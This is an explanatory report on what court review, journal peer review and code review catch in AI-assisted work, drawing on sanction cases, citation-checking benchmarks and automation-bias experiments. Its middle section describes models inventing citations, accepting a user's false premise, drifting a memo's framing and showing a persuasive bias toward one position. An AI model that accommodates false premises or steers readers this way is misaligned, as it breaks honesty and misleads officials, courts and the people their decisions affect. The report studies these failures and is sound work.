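# What legal cite-checking, peer review and code review catch in AI-assisted work, and what they miss

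## What do cite-checking, peer review and code review check, and how does AI work go wrong?

Cite-checking, peer review and code review are ways of examining work before other people rely on it. Lawyers and court staff cite-check a legal document by confirming that each source exists, that any quotations match it, and that it supports the statement it is cited for. Researchers review papers that others in their field submit to journals and conferences. Programmers read one another's changes before adding them to a shared program. All three practices are older than generative AI and developed in response to human mistakes.

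Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write part of what cite-checkers, peer reviewers and code reviewers read. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, cites a sample of 1,600 US federal civil complaints in which the text that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. People often claim that review catches the factual errors in such work but misses its bad premises and slanted framing. Testing that claim requires knowing what each kind of reviewer does and how AI-assisted work fails.

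### Courts

In a US civil case the two sides argue largely on paper, and the lawyer who signs a paper is its first reviewer. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* reproduces, requires a signature on every pleading and written motion, from a lawyer or from a party who has none. Anyone who presents such a paper certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry:

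- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- existing law supports the legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law;
- the factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation;
- the denials of the other side's facts are warranted too.

That list does not mention citations. In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Florida proposed adding a fifth certification, that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (Barksdale, *Rules Suggestion*, 2026). The wording came from the Supreme Court of Florida, which had added it to the state's own signature rule a day earlier, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). "Accurately cited" plausibly covers a real case cited for something it does not hold, but it does not cover a brief's starting assumptions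 or its slant. Lawyers also often sign without considering what the signature means, according to Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must serve the motion on the signer and then wait 21 days, during which the signer can withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can also act without a motion by ordering the signer to explain why the paper did not break the rule. Any sanction must go no further than deterrence requires. Appeals courts have their own powers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has cited an appellate rule on lawyers' discipline and its inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process.

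Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour. Under Minnesota's *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of law or fact, and must disclose any controlling authority that the lawyer knows to be directly adverse to the client. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains that this holds even if the other side failed to find the case. The disclosure duty covers only authority the lawyer knows about, so it does not apply if a model misses an adverse case and the lawyer never learns of it, though the general duty of competence may. Candour also does not require a lawyer to be balanced. *Persuasion Through Candor* (2019), an article on appellate advocacy, quotes a statement that a lawyer is "not required to present an impartial exposition of the law". Some slant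 in a brief is normal, and the court relies on the other side to answer it.

Opposing counsel reads a brief to reply to it. Lawyers have no affirmative duty to investigate everything the other side files, according to the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, but judges increasingly expect them to flag bad citations. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a 2026 appeal over a fall on a sidewalk, the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases in the injured woman's brief and asked the defence lawyers why they had not raised them. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but had concentrated on the part about the city.

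Law clerks do research for the judge and, by rule or by custom, have to look for more kinds of problems than anyone else in the process. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) instructs them to check the authorities in the lawyers' briefs for relevance and accuracy, and to do independent research in case the lawyers overlooked a controlling precedent. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025) gives the same advice to clerks who write bench memos, the documents that prepare a judge for oral argument. Klarfeld and McGinley's *The Appellate Court Bench Memorandum* (2019) says that a bench memo on an appeal has to help the judge "get past the advocacy" in the briefs. Clerks are therefore expected to look for both missing authority and one-sided framing. The judge alone decides, and can reject an argument for either reason without sanctioning anyone.

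### Journals and conferences

A paper submitted to a scientific journal goes first to an editor, who can reject it without consulting anyone else, a step called desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor sends it to specialists, usually two or three, who are normally unpaid and work from the manuscript and any supplementary files. They write reports, the editor decides, and the authors may have to revise the paper for another round of review. Large computer science conferences follow similar steps on a fixed timetable, with senior researchers called area chairs doing much of the editor's work.

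The Council of Science Editors' *2.3 Reviewer Roles and Responsibilities* says reviewers should judge the scientific merit, originality and scope of the work, and whether the authors describe their methods and analysis in enough detail for readers to assess them. Reviewers should also note ethical concerns, including close similarity to other papers they know of. A code of practice for journals, *Peer review process*, adds the quality of the authors' interpretation and the likely reproducibility of their results. These criteria are broad enough for a reviewer to object that a paper rests on a bad assumption or oversells its findings.

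References get less attention. The rules that many medical journals follow make authors alone responsible for accurate references, according to *ICMJE Updates 2025*, a summary by the publishing-services company Enago. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which issues those rules, added a section in January 2026 on the use of AI by authors, reviewers and editors (ICMJE (2026) is the annotated text). Many reviewers have no clear instructions and may take on the role "without any guidance", according to *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers.

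### Software teams

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the copy into the main version. The request shows which lines the programmer added or removed, generally with a short description of the purpose. Automated tools first build the program, run its tests, and scan the code for known kinds of mistakes and security weaknesses. Then one or more colleagues read the change, leave comments, and either approve it or ask for more work. Many teams block merging until the tests pass and a human approves the change.

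The approver has to judge whether the code matches its description, whether it fits the rest of the program, and whether other people can maintain it. Builds and tests automate much of what a cite-checker does by hand. If a model writes a call to a function that does not exist, for example, the build or a test will often fail. But tests compare a program's behaviour with what somebody expected of it, so if the programmer and the model both misunderstood what users needed, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding and pass.

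### Six ways for a memo to fail

An invented example shows the failures together. An official in a city transport department asks a model: "How can we make the night bus safer for shift workers, now that it has pushed up crime around its stops?" The model writes a memo. The official asks several times for a shorter, more decisive version, then sends the result to the city council.

The memo cites an article on night buses and street crime, giving a real journal's name, a volume and page numbers. No such article exists, and those pages hold a paper on another subject. This is a fabricated citation, meaning a reference whose source does not exist or whose identifying details belong to a different source.

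Further down, the memo cites a real evaluation of another city's night buses as finding that assaults rose after the service began. The evaluation found no measurable change. This kind of error is harder to spot because the cited source is real. In a court example, *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that a government lawyer's brief attributed phrases to a real appeals court decision, including "mere allegations" and "must have considered", that do not appear in that decision. The opposing party had raised the problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*, and the lawyer said an unfinished draft had been filed by accident.

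An omission is something material missing from the work, so nothing on the page points to it. A state grant pays for the buses, and the city must repay it if the service ends before 2028, but the memo does not mention the grant. Williams reports a legal equivalent in which a New York judge said that a major problem is AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division.

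The official's question also introduced an error. It assumed that the night bus had increased crime, but police figures show that crime rose just as fast in districts without one. The model could have challenged this assumption but based its answer on it, so the official's error reached the memo. This failure is premise acceptance, which legal researchers whom Williams cites call contra-factual bias.

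The first draft was about protecting shift workers. The last draft opens with disorder and cost and asks whether the city should keep the service at all, although the official never decided to change the question. This is framing drift, a gradual change in a text's emphasis, question or slant during AI-assisted drafting. It can happen while every sentence stays accurate.

Finally, the memo's first option is to hand the route to a private company, and it describes that option most warmly. This might be chance, or good advice. But if the same model favours private contractors whenever officials ask it about libraries, parking or refuse collection, it has a persuasive bias, a consistent lean in its suggestions that moves the writer or reader towards one position. Unlike drift, which may change different texts in different directions, a persuasive bias pushes many texts the same way.

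| Failure | What a reviewer of the memo would need in order to notice it |
|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The journal's table of contents, or a database search |
| Misrepresented source | The evaluation itself, and time to read the relevant part |
| Omission | Prior knowledge of the grant, or a fresh search of the city's records |
| Premise acceptance | Police figures for districts with and without the bus, and a reason to doubt a statement that looks like background |
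| Framing drift | The official's original request and the earlier drafts |
| Persuasive bias | Many texts from the same model on different subjects, or comparable memos that people wrote without it |

The council receives only the finished memo. Judges and journal reviewers also normally don't see the prompts or abandoned drafts. These readers can still notice that a text is slanted and object to it, but they can't tell from the text alone that the slant entered during drafting or that a model introduced it.

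### Remit, cost and detection

People who discuss review often conflate three questions whose answers can differ for the same error: whether the error falls within the reviewer's remit, whether it is easy to check, and whether reviewers catch it in practice. Searching for precedent that both sides missed is within a clerk's remit, but it takes a lot of work because the clerk has to redo part of the lawyers' research. A reference in a journal article may take only a minute to look up, but the guidance for reviewers concentrates on merit and method and leaves the reference list largely to the authors.

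Even an error that a check is supposed to catch, and that is easy to verify, can get through. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case that Williams discusses, a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify an AI tool's output independently, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing invented material.

How well reviewers catch errors should therefore be measured by the detection rate, the share of errors in the work that a review finds. This rate is hard to measure outside an experiment because it requires counting the errors that nobody noticed. Williams finds studies of how often particular legal AI tools fail, but none of how likely a reviewer is to catch the failure.

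The common claim is that reviewers catch errors they can settle by comparing the work with an outside record, because finding such errors is part of their job and they are easy to check. On this view, reviewers miss false premises and slanted framing because nobody asks them to look for these and checking would take too much work. Williams makes a related claim about lawyers but divides the errors slightly differently, arguing that people checking AI output can find invented citations but have a hard time noticing that a source has been misread or that something is missing. Williams bases this on the nature of the errors, without measured detection rates.

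Evidence could count against the common claim by showing that reviewers let through many errors that a quick search would have exposed, or that they are good at finding slanted framing when asked to look for it.

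## Why are some errors easier for reviewers to find than others?

Review stops an error only if a reviewer looks at the faulty part of the work, notices the fault, and raises an objection that others accept and act on. The chance of all this happening is a product:

*chance of looking × chance of noticing when looking × chance that the objection succeeds*

How often reviewers detect an error depends on how often they look at the part of the work that contains it and how often they notice it when they do. The chance that the error is then corrected also matters, because an error that a reviewer spots but the author explains away still reaches the reader.

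Both the invented article and the false premise about crime appear in the text of the night-bus memo. Suppose an analyst reviews the memo before the council votes. The percentages below are hypothetical.

| Error | Analyst looks | Notices when looking | Objection succeeds | Review stops the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | 50% | 90% | 90% | 40.5% |
| False premise | 5% | 40% | 60% | 1.2% |

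The error in the premise is unlikely to be stopped mainly because the analyst is unlikely to examine the premise. If the analyst were as likely to examine it as the citation, the chance of stopping the error would rise from 1.2% to 12%. Raising only the chance of noticing the error to 90% would increase that figure to 2.7%, and raising only the chance of success to 90% would increase it to 1.8%.

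Experiments differ on whether reviewers miss errors mainly because they don't look for them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check AI-drafted briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The whole difference came from checking fewer figures, but this was a single model working with explicit costs, and people may behave differently.

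In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 participants tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions. They had all been asked to check the figures, so telling a reviewer to examine a premise may achieve little if the reviewer doesn't understand the subject.

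### What raises the chances

Reviewers are more likely to look for errors that they can find quickly. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If an error takes R minutes to repair now and c minutes to deal with later, checking is worthwhile only when the share of drafts with errors is above κ/(c − R). If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, that threshold is about 0.85%. If κ is an hour instead, the threshold is about 10%. A sensible reviewer might therefore check every reference but not the premises, even if both kinds of error would do equal damage.

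In the model, when the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a worker who checks for the ideal length of time lets errors through at a rate equal to the threshold, however high the AI's rate is. A more accurate AI then mainly saves checking time, while easier checking reduces the number of errors that get through.

The harm from a missed error often falls on somebody other than the reviewer. If the reviewer would lose only an hour by missing an error, a five-minute check is worth their time only if the chance of finding one is at least about 10%. This is one reason it helps to have an opponent who could lose a case because of the error.

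A rule against a specific error can encourage people to look for it and help their objections succeed. New York's model court rule, which Williams examines, requires people who use AI to ensure that their filings contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Someone who objects to an invented case only has to show that it doesn't exist, while someone who objects to a premise usually has to win an argument and may have to offer a better premise. Even a small burden of this kind can discourage objections. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and those participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones.

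Errors are easier to find when reviewers can compare the work with an outside record and get a yes-or-no answer, provided they have access to that record. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. Most systems found over 80% of the non-existent cases. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, also found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Checking a page number takes less judgment than interpreting a court's decision, but for many cases page numbers are available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

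### Commission and omission

Williams divides the errors in AI-assisted legal drafting into omissions and errors of commission. Errors of commission, such as invented cases or misstated holdings, are in the text, and a reviewer can check them against a legal database. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), human-factors research uses the same terms for users' mistakes: following a tool's bad advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem the tool did not flag is an error of omission.

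Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal an omission "even in principle", and that the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. This is true for a reviewer who has only the brief, because a brief that overlooks a decision can read exactly like one written when no such decision exists.

A specialist may remember a decision that the brief leaves out, and some reviewers have the source material. Even so, omissions are hard for AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems tested caught 93 between them, and all seven they missed were omissions.

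Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI reviewers the transcript of a medical consultation along with a clinical note about it. They measured how often a reviewer scored a flawed note below the correct version, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight reviewer designs, the results were 79–94% when the researchers had added or altered something and 50–63% when they had removed a fact. (In a separate study that they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.)

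Fox and colleagues got better results by telling the reviewer to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which turns "is anything missing?" into a series of yes-or-no questions. The best version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. This result qualifies Williams's argument, but the method still missed most of the notes with omissions. It also needs a source that contains everything relevant, which a lawyer looking for missed precedent doesn't have. Williams draws a similar contrast with eDiscovery, the search for relevant documents in a lawsuit, where the collection is fixed and people can use samples to estimate how much the search missed.

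A false premise that appears in the text, such as the memo's claim about crime, is an error of commission by Williams's definition. The argument that review cannot work even in principle therefore doesn't apply to it. Framing drift is closer to an error of omission, because the reviewer never receives the earlier drafts that contain the evidence for it.

### Process in place of evidence

Williams also examined the rules, policies and training materials that govern AI in New York's courts. They repeatedly call for evidence on how often AI tools fail, but Williams argues that this evidence mostly does not exist. Institutions instead require training, checklists, written policies, and a signature certifying that someone reviewed the work. Williams calls this substituting process for evidence, and says that policies are convenient because they can be audited, but also create "the illusion of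 diligence". A certificate shows that someone claims to have reviewed the work, but it doesn't show how likely they were to notice an error.

Collecting the missing evidence would take far more work than a typical pilot test. The American Bar Association allows lawyers to check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Williams describes how a lawyer might try a tool on a handful of documents and then trust it. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below 0.85% would require checking 352 drafts and finding no errors in any of them. New York guidance nevertheless tells legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates.

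People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, AI-trained doctors who saw erroneous AI recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than those who saw error-free ones. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

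### Automation bias and fluent text

Those doctors showed automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This bias affects both whether people check for errors and whether they notice them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In the emissions experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, while a small bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

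Automation bias can also make reviewers miss more omissions. In an experiment reported in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts annotated text with or without automated suggestions. The experts corrected most of the wrong labels. But when the tool had left out passages that needed marking, the median expert with suggestions marked 58% of them, compared with 74% for experts without suggestions.

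AI-written text is usually fluent, and people tend to treat text that is easy to read as familiar and true. That habit is less useful when fluent prose takes almost no effort to produce. In a user study reported in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers gave fluent but false passages an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could explain.

The software company Atlassian tested the effect of polish on review more directly by asking 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal for reducing IT support requests. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the new help site, and it measured success by web traffic instead of by the number of requests. Reviewers of a version polished by AI were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the bad measure. They also spent 62% more time on the review, so they weren't simply skimming. Adding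 the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback almost eliminated the effect.

### Starting from the author's premise

A reviewer may also accept the author's premise without realising it. Psychologists study this with trick questions, the best known of which is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the biblical story is about Noah. The leading explanation is that people check whether a question roughly matches what they remember, and look more closely only if it doesn't. Moses is similar enough to Noah to pass, but people notice the error if Moses is replaced with Nixon.

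Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, warned 98 students that some questions might be unanswerable and offered "can't say" as an option every time. The students still answered almost half of the questions with false premises as if they were sound. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers helped only a little. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, reported that false premises are also easier to miss when they are rare. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to miss one in an AI draft that is mostly accurate.

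Fluency may strengthen this illusion, but the evidence is weaker. Song and Schwarz (2008) found that 15 of 17 students answered "two" when the Moses question was in a clear font, compared with 8 of 15 when the font was hard to read (*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*). The hard-to-read font also led to fewer correct answers on an ordinary question, and the samples were small. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) tested a related claim, that hard-to-read fonts help people solve maths problems. The pooled results of the original experiment and 16 replication attempts did not support it.

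These experiments mostly use trivia with one wrong name. A premise in a policy memo or a research paper may be harder to check, but the reviewer may also have more time and know the subject better.

### Do experts notice bad premises?

Experts often challenge premises in their own field, but they can still miss false ones. A transport economist reviewing a claim about a night bus's effect on crime would probably ask how crime had changed in districts without one. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested biology and history graduate students with questions that contained false premises, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer false premises in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the researchers put the errors in bold and underlined them.

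Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't always remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In Atlassian's experiment, by contrast, polish made no meaningful difference to how many flaws managers found.

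The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave domain experts tasks that fitted their work. Many participants in the other studies were online workers with no stake in the task, so the experts may have done better partly because they had a reason to look carefully. Reviewers can therefore find false premises, but they are most likely to do so when they specialise in the exact subject, and a law clerk or a city council has to deal with many subjects.

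## What do courts catch in AI-assisted filings, and what do they miss?

Courts leave a detailed public record of the AI errors they catch, because judges usually explain their sanctions in writing. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a man sued an airline in New York over an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and it invented at least six court decisions for their brief, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, his lawyers filed what appeared to be copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The judge punished the lawyers for standing by the fake decisions after others had questioned them, as well as for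 the original error.

### How many cases courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed (68%) came from the United States, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill (2026). The database covers the United States best because American court records are easier to get.

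A case qualifies for Charlotin's database if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material that an AI invented. An accusation from the other side is usually not enough. The database therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer quietly withdrew, or that a judge ignored, so it can't show what share of errors courts catch.

The main categories are fabricated authorities, false quotations, misrepresented authorities, and outdated authorities, such as decisions a later court has overturned. One filing can contain several kinds of error. The *Mata* entry lists ten fabrications of case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. The categories don't cover briefs that overlook an important decision, start from a false premise or give a slanted account.

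Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though Charlotin may still add decisions from those weeks. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and doubts that hallucinations are a major problem for the courts.

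The errors may also have become harder to spot. Elrod (2026) observed in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a Fifth Circuit ruling from February, that AI errors are now often false quotations from real cases or misstatements of them, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. If that shift continued during the year, some of the decline may reflect errors that no judge noticed.

Counts for Britain also depend on what they include. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October by including suspected ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a senior judge's ruling that did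 not exist.

Most of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves, but more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers, all decided by early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's in 31%.

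Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved tools from Westlaw, which is mainly a database of real case law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering.

Lawyers in small practices often have nobody to check their work, which may explain part of the pattern that Pfefferkorn found. A large firm's staff may also catch more errors before filing, and those errors never reach the database. The figures don't include how many AI-assisted filings each type of firm produces, so they can't show which type makes errors most often.

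### What three appeals courts found

The lawyer in *Fletcher* filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, though the judges did not identify any invented cases. The brief claimed, for example, that an appeals court had reversed a sanction that it had upheld. It also attributed an invented phrase to the other side's brief. The other side's lawyers were well placed to recognise that phrase as false, but a reply is normally the last brief in an appeal, so they had no brief left to object in.

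The lawyer first learned of the errors three months after filing the brief, when the judges listed them and ordered the lawyer to explain them. The judges fined the lawyer $2,500, partly for evasive answers about AI. The same court had earlier proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked the result. It dropped the proposal after many commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy.

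In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, listed over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in briefs from two Tennessee lawyers (Bush, 2026, *Whiting v. City of Athens*). The list left out typing errors and anything only arguably false. The lawyers' opponent, a small city, had helped expose the problem with a footnote suggesting that the citations were not genuine. The judges then had to check every citation individually. They fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay the city's legal fees and twice its costs. The lawyers never answered when the court asked whether they had used AI.

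One of the Tennessee briefs also argued from a false premise, that the trial judge had imposed earlier sanctions without being asked and without warning. The appeals judges found the city's motion requesting those sanctions in the case file. That one document was enough to disprove the premise, but a single document rarely settles what caused an accident or what a statute is for.

In the third case, *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, punished two immigration lawyers whose briefs contained non-existent cases, misattributed quotations and gross misrepresentations of real decisions. *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026) reports that the lawyers had not vetted the citations used by unlicensed brief writers and were suspended for six months. Despite these errors, the court had already granted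 the petition of their clients, asylum seekers who were mainly challenging an immigration judge's decision not to believe them.

A fake citation therefore doesn't prove that the argument around it is wrong. In *Whiting*, too, the judges thought some genuine case law might have supported the appeal, although the appeal failed. But a fake citation can be a sign that the argument's premise is wrong. Bush quotes a California appeals court's observation that AI tools are more likely to invent cases when few real ones fit the request, such as when a lawyer asks for authority for a principle that has none.

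In an Australian appeal from May 2023, a man representing himself asked a state court to transfer criminal proceedings to a court in another state. The judges found that they had no power to do this and that the authorities he cited for it were fictitious. They suspected that he had used a program such as ChatGPT. In a case like this, looking up the citations also exposes the false claim they were meant to support. If newer models stop inventing cases but still cite loosely related real ones for unsupported principles, judges will lose an easy warning sign.

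### Can software check the citations?

Liu and colleagues, who planted errors in legal briefs, also measured how often models make such errors. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its volume and page. They did not count real cases cited for claims they don't support, so the true error rates are higher.

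The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. These results don't conflict with Charlotin's explanation for the decline in recorded cases during 2026, because the researchers did not test any models from that year.

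Liu and colleagues then divided citation errors into five types. The first two are fabricated citations, as in the night-bus example, and the last is a misrepresented source. The right-hand column shows how many of the planted errors GPT-5 found when it could search legal databases and the web.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | Over 80% |
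| Case name mismatch | The name belongs to one real case and the volume and page to another | Over 80% |
| Incorrect page reference | The case is right, but the cited page doesn't support the text | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words don't appear in the case | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | The case doesn't support the statement | 83.2% |

The result for misquotations is impressive because the researchers had replaced only one or two words in each quotation with near-synonyms. Even a reader who knew the case might easily miss such a change. Weaker models found only about half of the misquotations and misrepresentations.

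Across all five types GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, a measure known as recall. Its precision, the share of its flags that pointed to a planted error, was 40.8%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is low if either is low:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

GPT-5 had 40.8% precision and 84.4% recall, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 55.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had lower recall (62.8%) but much higher precision (76.1%) when running the model Opus 4.8. Its F1 score of 68.8% was the highest in the study.

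When precision is low, a law clerk spends time looking up citations that turn out to be correct. A clerk who used GPT-5 on excerpts like those in the study would have to check about 207 flagged passages to find 84 errors, and would miss another 16.

The clerk would be worse off with ordinary briefs, because most are far more accurate than the dataset, in which about a quarter of the citations contained an error. If each flag refers to one citation, the results imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 40% of the correct citations and Claude Code about 6%. The table applies these rough rates to a brief with 50 citations, one of which is wrong.

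| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging the wrong citation | 84% | 63% |
| Correct citations flagged by mistake | About 20 | About 3 |

GPT-5 would still save the clerk some work, because about 30 of the 50 citations would need no further attention. But a clerk who got used to false alarms might stop taking the flags seriously. Claude Code would be less annoying to use but more likely to miss the error.

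Some false alarms come from gaps in free legal databases. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup on CourtListener, a large free collection of court decisions, could not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, flagged about two-thirds, apparently because it treated absence from CourtListener as proof that a case didn't exist. In 37% of the GPT-5 misses that the researchers examined, the model ran out of its 30 permitted steps before checking the citation. Longer briefs would make this worse, although a higher step limit would help.

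The software also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes in the original briefs, which lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Opposing lawyers and court staff presumably had a chance to read those briefs.

### What opponents add

None of the five error types covers a brief that addresses the wrong question or omits an important decision. An opposing lawyer can raise either problem without knowing that a model wrote the brief, and has a client who benefits from it. While researching the other side of the argument, the opponent may well find an omitted decision that would defeat the brief, even if the first lawyer never knew of it and so had no duty to disclose it. The opponent can also attack the brief's premise and give the judge a different account of the same facts.

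Opponents have been effective at catching misrepresented sources. In *Fivehouse*, according to the court's order, the opponent pointed out misstated holdings as well as false quotations, and the judge checked and agreed. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a similar episode in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January 2026, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief included made-up quotations and credited real cases with legal rules they don't contain. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, and the defendants objected again. Software that only compared quotations with their sources would have found no errors in the corrected brief.

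The lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the citations himself. His firm had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output, and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. The judge fined him $2,500 but spared the firm because of these safeguards. As in *LNU*, the side with the false citations won the underlying dispute.

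Objecting to errors doesn't always stop them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyers found six non-existent cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defendant's side attributed them to citation or formatting errors, then cited more fake cases, 23 in all.

Opponents also have little reason to report errors that help their own client. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases in these briefs were real, and a judge could reasonably take such a concession for a deliberate choice. Hicks concludes that catching it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. That is usually the lawyer who signs the brief, who may have used the model to avoid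 spending time on it.

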